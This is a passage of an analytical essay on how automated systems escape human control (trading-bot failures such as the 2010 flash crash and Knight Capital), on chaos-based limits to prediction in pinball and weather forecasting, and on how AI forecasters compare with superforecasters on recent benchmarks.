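In none of these cases does anyone else gain the control that people lose. Chin and colleagues give the example of two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs drove one book above $23 million in 2011. According to Michael Eisen, the biologist who reported the case, one program set its price each day at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by:

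0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

That is a rise of 27% a day, with a doubling time (the time an uncorrected error takes to double) of about three days. At that rate, a $100 book would cost more than $23 million after 52 days. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had set prices by hand.

The example supports only part of the third view, because the programs acted about once a day. Either seller could have corrected the price at any time over several weeks, but neither was looking. The interaction of two simple rules produced an absurd result even at that slow pace.

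One could also object that this view depends largely on how it defines loss of control. If a broken thermostat counts, then people have unsurprisingly been losing control for a long time. Chin and colleagues accept that many such losses are brief or harmless, and they ask who has lost control and at what level. A delivery company that loses a truck, for example, can still deliver its parcels with another. The market cases are more informative than the definition because they show how much damage simple programs did and how long people took to recover.

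### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American markets, jointly investigated the "flash crash". The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes the findings they released on 30 September 2010. Prices were already falling on 6 May because of fears about Greek debt. Liquidity, the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much, was also falling. Buy orders waiting for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell from nearly $6 billion at the start of the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 in the afternoon.

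| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency trading programs, which had bought some of these contracts, start selling them, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same kind of program trades over 27,000 contracts but adds only about 200 to its holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
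| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares keep falling, and some trade for a cent |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts had traded, it would sell 900. This rule reduced selling when trading slowed, but high-frequency programs were keeping the volume up by rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. That brought in no new buyers, so the fund's program sold faster just as buyers were disappearing. It finished in about 20 minutes. The same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a method that also took price and time into account.

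CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied that the fund was legitimately protecting a $75 billion portfolio, and that its contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. This is a weak defence of the program, because the total volume includes the contracts that were being traded back and forth. But it fits the third view well, since a program with a small share of the trading could not have caused the crash without other traders reacting.

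An automatic rule triggered the five-second pause, and CME Group says the rule worked as designed. Five seconds is long enough for a person to notice that trading has stopped, but not to work out why. During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers placed orders. The regulators credited the pause with helping to stabilise the price, though one event isn't enough to tell whether the price would have recovered without it.

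Pauses had a different effect in the market for individual shares. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop after large price moves so that staff could check whether the prices were real. This was sensible for each firm, but it meant that many buyers withdrew at once while staff deliberated. Partly as a result, sell orders met "stub quotes", which SIFMA (2020), a securities industry trade association, describes as placeholder prices of as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Firms posted them to satisfy a duty to quote a price, without expecting anyone to trade at it.

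CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. The index regained much of the loss before the close.

SIFMA lists "spoofing" among the main causes of the crash. Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over this in 2015, and he pleaded guilty the following year. But Sarao was trying to make money, and a crash on this scale still required many other programs to react as they did.

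### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost control of its router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight was a large American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

Knight stopped using one function of the router in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, its programmers moved the part that counted the shares already bought or sold, and nobody tested the old function again. Without the count, the old function could no longer tell when an order was complete. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old function's switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

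When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on the old function, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the error. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

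Knight had 45 minutes, so reaction time can't explain this. Staff also had early signs of trouble. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the disabled function. But Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them as they arrived.

Senior staff at Knight saw the unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account that held them also collected positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits or raise an alarm when the firm exceeded them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency and no clear rule on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

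The technicians therefore looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then began to run the old function as well, which made the problem worse. Most of the feedback delay went into finding out what was wrong. In the SEC's words, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A faulty system that sent one order a second would have sent 2,700 in 45 minutes instead of millions.

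Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions built up, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed it. If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have reached the limit in less than a second:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million per second

Another part of the firm already had software that stopped some trading strategies when their losses grew too large. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a system was still using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others could fail in a similar way.

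This was a serious loss of control for Knight, though not for the market as a whole. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy before it merged with its competitor Getco. But the case does not show that people are generally too slow to control fast systems, because Knight could have prevented the loss by having a second technician check the installation, or limited it by disconnecting the router before looking for the fault.

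### Crashes that last less than a second

Some market events end too quickly for anyone to disconnect a system. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They defined a crash as a price falling at least ten times before it rose again, and by more than 0.8% in total. A spike was the same pattern in the other direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes across many stocks, or roughly a dozen per trading day. One crash and one spike that they examined closely each lasted 25 milliseconds.

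Shorter events were much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than about a second fitted a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The power law stopped fitting when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950.

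A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that their king is in checkmate, so Johnson and colleagues interpret the change as the point at which people can no longer respond. People and machines set prices together over longer timescales, but the market enters an "all-machine phase" at shorter ones. They suggest that crashes and spikes have different thresholds because most traders own shares, so they respond as fast as they can to a sudden fall but less urgently to a rise.

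They support this with a model in which N traders each look at the last m price movements and follow the strategy that has worked best recently. The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, the traders spread out and their actions largely cancel. If there are fewer, many traders follow the same strategy and move the price together. The typical size of a price movement, in the model's units, is then:

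- **More strategies than traders:** about √N × √(1 − N ÷ 2^(m+1))
- **Fewer strategies than traders:** at least about N ÷ √(3 × 2^(m+1))

Suppose a market has 1,000 traders. If they look at the last 12 price movements, they have 8,192 possible strategies, and the typical price movement is about 30. If they look at only the last three, they have 16 strategies, and the typical movement is at least 144. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so Johnson and colleagues expect them to use little past information and crowd into the same few strategies.

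The data show when prices moved but not who traded, so the link to human reaction times is indirect. Johnson and colleagues say that there may be other explanations and that testing them may require trading records that identify the traders. A short event also doesn't prove that only machines were involved. If a person places a very large order, the exchange's computer can match it against dozens of waiting offers within milliseconds, each at a worse price than the last.

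### The case that missing liquidity matters more

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded American stocks in 2014 and another 100 in 2021, using nearly the same definition. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 came from a single stock, American Airlines, on one day during a wave of speculative buying. They compared their results with earlier work on 2007 and 2008, which found that 60% of the events were each triggered by a single large order.

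The main finding is that liquidity plays the dominant role. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event began, a sign that few orders were waiting. The largest price jumps also tended to come after little trading, whereas many programs reacting to one another would be expected to produce a lot of it. Most events happened just after the main session opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when traders cancel many of their orders. A cancelled order can leave a gap between the remaining prices, and even a modest purchase or sale can then move the price across it.

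Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter whether the traders responsible for the events are people or machines, since both can cancel orders and place large ones. The events followed similar patterns in all the years they compared, even though programs accounted for 92% of the volume in American shares by 2019. But high-frequency programs were already common in 2007, so the comparison includes no period without them. The researchers also lacked the full record of waiting orders, and they don't rule out other mechanisms.

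Their analysis makes the all-machine phase less convincing as an explanation, since missing orders can account for many of the same events. It is a weaker objection to the broader view that people can't respond in time. Programs can make liquidity disappear by withdrawing their orders, as happened in May 2010, and people can't respond to a price that moves 0.8% in a fraction of a second, whatever the cause. That last point is true almost by definition, because both studies selected events shorter than 1.5 seconds. It is less clear how much this matters, since a brief jump in one share price can cost whoever trades at that moment but rarely threatens anything larger.

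### How far the lesson extends beyond markets

Markets show that simple programs can produce results none of their owners wanted, and that the harm can grow faster than people can diagnose it. But markets are a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere, because trading is almost entirely digital and designed to be fast. Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable built to save traders five milliseconds, and few other industries would pay for that.

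Mistakes in markets are also unusually easy to contain. Trades pass through exchanges that can halt trading for everyone at once, which makes remedies such as circuit breakers and speed bumps possible. Exchanges can sometimes undo the damage as well. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. But after Knight's error they cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore most of its losses.

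Physical harm is harder to reverse. Chin and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. Harm from a military system that fires by mistake would be just as hard to reverse.

The trading programs were easier to investigate than AI agents because they were simpler. The fund's selling rule in 2010 fits into one sentence, and anyone with the code could have worked out what it would do next. Even so, regulators took nearly five months to publish a full account of events that lasted about half an hour.

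## How far ahead anything can be predicted

Knowing the fund's selling rule would not have been enough to predict the crash of May 2010, which also depended on how thousands of other traders and programs reacted. Barak and Edelman expect such limits on long-range forecasts in general. A faster computer can help when a forecast is hard because it needs more calculation, but it can't make up for missing information.

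### How small errors grow

Some errors grow slowly. If someone misjudges a train's speed by 1%, the predicted position is wrong by one kilometre after 100 kilometres and by two after 200. But in a chaotic system, a small error keeps doubling at roughly regular intervals until the forecast is useless.

A simple example shows why calculation can't fix this. The rule is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by ten, then drop the whole number in front of the decimal point. Starting from 0.739402, the first step gives 0.39402 and the second gives 0.9402. If the starting number was measured to six decimal places, each step loses one of them, and after six steps the value depends entirely on digits that nobody measured. The rule is known exactly and the arithmetic is easy, but predicting 12 steps takes 12 decimal places, which means measuring the starting number a million times more precisely.

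The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let δ be the error in the initial measurement, and let λ (the Lyapunov exponent) be the rate at which errors grow. After a time t, the error is δ × e^(λt), where e is about 2.718. Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes no better than a guess from long-run averages. The prediction horizon T is the time the error takes to grow from δ to Δ:

δ × e^(λT) = Δ

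T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ ÷ δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of the exponential. The error doubles every ln 2 ÷ λ, so halving the initial error always extends the horizon by that same amount of time. If errors double every day, predicting ten days further ahead requires initial measurements 1,024 times more accurate. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call this pattern "logarithmic returns" and argue that it puts a low ceiling on some abilities, however intelligent the forecaster.

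Computing speed doesn't appear in the formula. It can help indirectly, because a faster computer can combine more measurements and so reduce δ. Otherwise, extra speed helps only when a slower calculation would finish after the event.

Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system often stay predictable beyond the prediction horizon. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

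### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger works through the example of an idealised pinball table, where a ball moves without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres and is at least 5 centimetres from the others. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose that two possible paths of the ball are a tiny distance d apart when they reach a disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, the two paths strike it at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d ÷ R, and the reflection doubles it. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, the paths are at least this far apart:

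2 × (L ÷ R) × d = 2 × (5 ÷ 2) × d = 5d

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 12 bounces make it larger than the radius of a disk:

0.0000000001 metres × 5¹² = 0.024 metres, or 2.4 centimetres

At that point, the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. In the formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, and Δ is 2 centimetres, which gives these horizons:

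| Uncertainty at the start | Predictable bounces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres, about the width of a hair | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times smaller | 7.6 |
| 1,000 times smaller again, the width of an atom | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction by only about four bounces, so the exact limit on precision hardly matters. Heninger treats an atom's width as a limit set by quantum mechanics. That overstates the quantum limit for something as heavy as a steel ball, although the surfaces of the ball and disks are uneven at that scale anyway.

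A ball moving at one metre a second makes 12 bounces in about 0.6 seconds. An ordinary computer can calculate those bounces in a tiny fraction of that time, but a computer a million times faster would be no better at predicting the thirteenth.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

There seems to be a limit to how far better measurements can extend weather forecasts, because very small errors grow faster than larger ones. The formula alone implies no such limit. Suppose that halving the initial error once adds a day to the forecast, halving it again adds half a day, and the next halving adds a quarter. However many times forecasters repeat this, they never gain more than two days in total. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes the result as a fixed horizon, "no matter how small the initial uncertainty".

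Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this limit in a physics-based model used by the German weather service. They ran sets of five simulations from slightly different starting conditions and measured how long the high-altitude winds in each set took to diverge substantially. Then they shrank the starting differences from the uncertainty in today's forecasts down to a thousandth of it. The time to diverge grew steadily until the differences were about a tenth of today's uncertainty, then grew more slowly and levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In other physics-based simulations, the limit was somewhat later, at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

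Selz and Craig also tested six AI weather models, and none reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. Some showed no limit, and others showed one only because computing errors added noise to the forecasts. Selz and Craig think the training data is probably the cause, because records of past weather contain errors far larger than the tiny differences in the experiment.

The limit is in dispute. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used Google's AI model GraphCast to make forecasts for every day of 2020, and adjusted the starting conditions until the forecasts better fitted the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and in a smaller set of forecasts some skill lasted 33 days.

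Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because adjusting the starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a second AI model, that model's errors fell by at most 21%. The results are a reason to doubt that two weeks is an exact limit, but it is not yet known whether anyone can find such starting conditions in advance.

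### What AI added to weather forecasting

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its first one into daily use in February 2025. Its later AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts, runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to ECMWF (2025). Google's *WeatherNext 2* describes a model that makes each forecast in under a minute on a single chip, while physics-based methods take hours on a supercomputer.

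AI has extended useful weather forecasts by only about a day. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI model's errors are 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's, up to 15 days ahead, and that its rain forecasts stay useful for up to one day longer. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports a gain of 18 to 24 hours for the American weather agency's AI ensemble. Google reports a full day's improvement for tropical cyclones.

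A thousandfold saving in energy thus came with roughly one more day of foresight. This suggests that computing was not the main obstacle to forecasting further ahead, though it doesn't show how much a thousand times more computing would help, because the forecasting centres mostly kept the saving instead of using it to improve accuracy. ECMWF's AI ensemble still gets its starting conditions from the physics-based system, so it begins with the same errors. Daryl Kleist of NOAA, the American agency, told TechSpot that much of the gain in skill comes from training data that older physics-based models helped to produce.

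Better information can help more. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) presents a model that uses live satellite data and can start a new forecast every hour. Google reports that the model cuts error scores for rain and snow by up to half compared with physics-based models.

Beyond two weeks, forecasters mostly predict changes in the odds of different kinds of weather. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces an AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. At the end of November, it predicted that Christmas week would be about 1°C warmer than normal in most of Europe, but nobody can tell from such a forecast which day will be wet. The model also predicts the tropical storms of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pattern that travels around the globe, about eight days further ahead than the physics-based system. AI can therefore predict further ahead where slow patterns exist, even after most of the information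 about the initial weather is lost.

### Predicting how lives turn out

Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for a society, so the formula can't give a prediction horizon for human events. Heninger and Johnson point out that single nerve cells and small networks of them can behave chaotically. They think it likely that chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they also say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

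A more direct test is to give researchers a lot of data about people and see how well they can predict what happens to those people next. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest such test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study of American children born around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Interviewers collected information at birth and at ages one, three, five and nine.

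The organisers gave each team 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, along with the outcomes at age 15 for half of them. The teams then had to predict six outcomes for the other families:

- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- the household's material hardship
- whether the household was evicted
- whether the main caregiver lost a job
- whether the main caregiver took part in job training

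The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They scored predictions by R², which is 0 for a forecaster who predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries reached about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by just 11%:

√(1 − 0.2) = 0.89

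The best entries were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related.

The teams all worked from the same data, so their results may reflect the limits of that data rather than a ceiling on how well anyone can predict a life. Their errors depended much more on which family they were predicting than on which method they used, as one would expect if the data lacked facts that mattered for some families. The interviews recorded nothing after age nine, and many entries were blank. The teams also had to learn how nearly 13,000 variables mattered from only about 2,100 families with known outcomes.

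More frequent records, or information about teachers, friends and neighbours, might make the predictions much better. But no record made at age nine can include a car accident at age twelve. The Challenge can't show how much of the error came from facts nobody recorded and how much from events nobody could have foreseen.

### Why chaos need not protect people from a better forecaster

Ganguly (2025) lists the prediction horizon as one of the strict limits on "algorithmic intelligence". Most of Heninger's critics accept the mathematics but dispute what it implies about power. One commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* writes that an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". People face the same limits and usually start with worse information. A pinball player who measures to a hair's width can plan three bounces ahead, while a rival with atomic precision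 can plan nearly twelve.

If chaos made planning hopeless for AI, it would make it hopeless for people too. As a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out, people deal with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes, and a roof keeps out rain whether or not anyone forecast it.

Many systems aren't chaotic in any way that matters to a planner. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, and most software gives the same output for the same input. A planner can also keep to the predictable parts of a chaotic system. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and then send it up a ramp that reliably returns it. Being unable to predict the thirteenth bounce of a free ball therefore hardly limits their scores. One reviewer of the post quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing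 a ball, until fatigue stops them.

A planner can also correct errors as they appear, as a thermostat does. AI Impacts accepts that someone might still control unpredictable people by making corrections faster than the errors grow.

Heninger's argument still applies to plans that can't be adjusted along the way. A secret plan of this kind that depends on a long chain of particular events is as fragile as a long pinball shot. A lack of information can also outweigh an advantage in intelligence. One commenter compares this to the board game Go, in which even a perfect player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. Another replies that people are giving AI systems as many such advantages as they can.

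### Room above human foresight

Kaj Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that people are close to them. Part of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) predicted events 300 days ahead better than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. The other participants must therefore have been well short of any limit.

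Sotala also cites research suggesting that people can follow only about three causes through about six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop. One professor used three causes (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after communism. Unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government was slower to close failing factories than it had promised. A forecaster with an explicit model could add the pace of factory closures to it, and a computer could keep track of thousands of causes.

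What counts as unpredictable also changes with knowledge and tools. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. By 2015, a program could judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. The consequences of an unforeseen shock may also be easier to predict than the shock itself. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, a forecaster could have usefully estimated how likely the Taliban were to hand over Osama bin Laden.

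These examples make it plausible that AI could forecast better than people, but they don't show how much better. The tournament shows that ordinary forecasters can be beaten, but not that the best ones can. The Fragile Families Challenge also gives some reason to doubt that tracking more causes makes forecasts much better, since models using thousands of variables predicted barely better than one using four.

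Forecasters also need to find out whether they were right. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters and chess masters performed well while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed poorly, and traced much of the difference to the quality of their feedback. An AI system can practise on past events, but however fast it runs, it would still have to wait ten years to check a new ten-year forecast.

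## How well AI systems forecast human events today

Researchers can soon check forecasts about the next few months, and since 2024 several groups have asked both AI systems and skilled people to make them. The results are also relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitics.

### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will lose a confidence vote:

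If it loses: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

If it survives: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on every question. Forecasters do best, on average, by giving the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Saying 50% would give 0.25, and saying 100% would give an average of 0.30.

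A Brier score means little by itself, because anyone can score close to 0 on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. To compare forecasters fairly, researchers must either give them all the same questions or adjust the scores for difficulty.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. "Market questions" come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 36 cents, its price implies a chance of about 36%.

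The human scores are more than two years old. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark, 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. AI systems have answered newer questions since then, so the organisers adjust for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the Brier score that the market price would have earned. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions with known outcomes, and the market scored 0.1003:

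0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

The negative result means that the superforecasters were slightly more accurate than the market.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). A p-value of 0.41 means that two equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least this much, in this direction, 41% of the time.

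Finding no difference between the forecasters doesn't prove they are equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The Institute, which runs ForecastBench, says the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

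### A live contest with professionals

FutureEval compares people and AI systems more directly, because both answer the same new questions. Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs it, picks ten professional forecasters and the ten AI bots that did best on a separate set of questions. It combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, the two teams had 99 questions in common, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter.

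| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, the 20.03-point gap Metaculus found in the second quarter of 2025 is roughly the difference between giving 80% and 65% to an event that then happens. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between 80% and 79.8%.

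*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap between the professional and bot teams, so the result doesn't show which team was better. The best individual forecasters were still human, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot, compared with nine of ten in the spring.

These results are more convincing than most earlier claims that AI had caught up, because the models were forecasting events that had not yet happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' research and other studies, found that the earlier claims mostly came from tests on past events. A model may have seen the outcome of a past event in its training data, or may find it in a misdated search result.

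### The human baseline and the choice of questions

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with people who worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and a randomised trial found that teams outperformed individuals.

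The age of ForecastBench's baseline is a weakness, but it can't explain the FutureEval results, because current professionals answered the same questions as the AI systems there. In July, Good Judgment still cited Metaculus' finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but neither 2026 season supports that finding. The point about teamwork is stronger, because FutureEval combines forecasts by formula and scores them at a single moment, so it doesn't measure what people gain by revising their forecasts over several weeks.

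The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public yet. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July comparison.

Good Judgment also argues that the questions suit machines. A system that can quickly search long records has an obvious advantage on dataset questions, as the Institute accepts. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus adds that about half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered them nearly settled.

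FutureEval's results give this objection some support. In spring 2026, the bots did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number but worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these groups of questions were small. All the questions had answers within months, so the results offer little evidence of how well bots forecast decades-long changes or situations without precedent.

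### Whether the systems only repeat the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, out of a maximum of 1. A system could therefore score well by copying the market.

Dominus tested this in August 2026 with 527 sets of forecasts. Among so many, a few would beat the market by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 442 were reliably worse than the market price and none were reliably better. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which higher is better:

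| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models would have scored better by repeating the price than by adjusting it. They had no access to news, so their poor scores without the price are weak evidence of how well systems that can search the web would forecast.

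The test is also a little stricter than Dominus's description suggests. The scores compare forecasts with the price on the day they were due, which is ten days newer than the price the forecasters were shown. Dominus describes the result as a failure to beat the older price, but 69 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored higher than they would have by repeating it. Some of them may have been lucky, since Dominus didn't test each entry against that baseline.

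Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction because other people had singled out both weeks earlier. That reasoning is sound for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's standard of comparison, but weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it was already leading on much the same data.

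The market is a strong benchmark, so a forecaster can fall short of it and still be good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with some bias in important areas. The superforecasters and the AI both saw market prices, so the comparison between them was fair in that respect. But matching superforecasters on questions with market prices doesn't show that AI would do equally well where no market exists. FutureEval is better evidence on that point, although its bots may have found market prices online for some questions.

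### The underestimated progress of AI

Forecasters have had particular trouble predicting the progress of AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved at the time.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is about a century of combined agent time, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

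The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of it, discovered with Anthropic's model Claude, on 20 November. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that just before the proof was announced, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution around 2035. Some of them had probably not updated their forecasts for a while, so they may actually have expected one somewhat earlier. Claude did no better, giving a proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

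One such miss can't show that the 5% forecast was unreasonable, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. It does favour anyone who gave a higher number. If another forecaster had said 50%, the event would have been ten times as likely on that forecaster's view:

0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10

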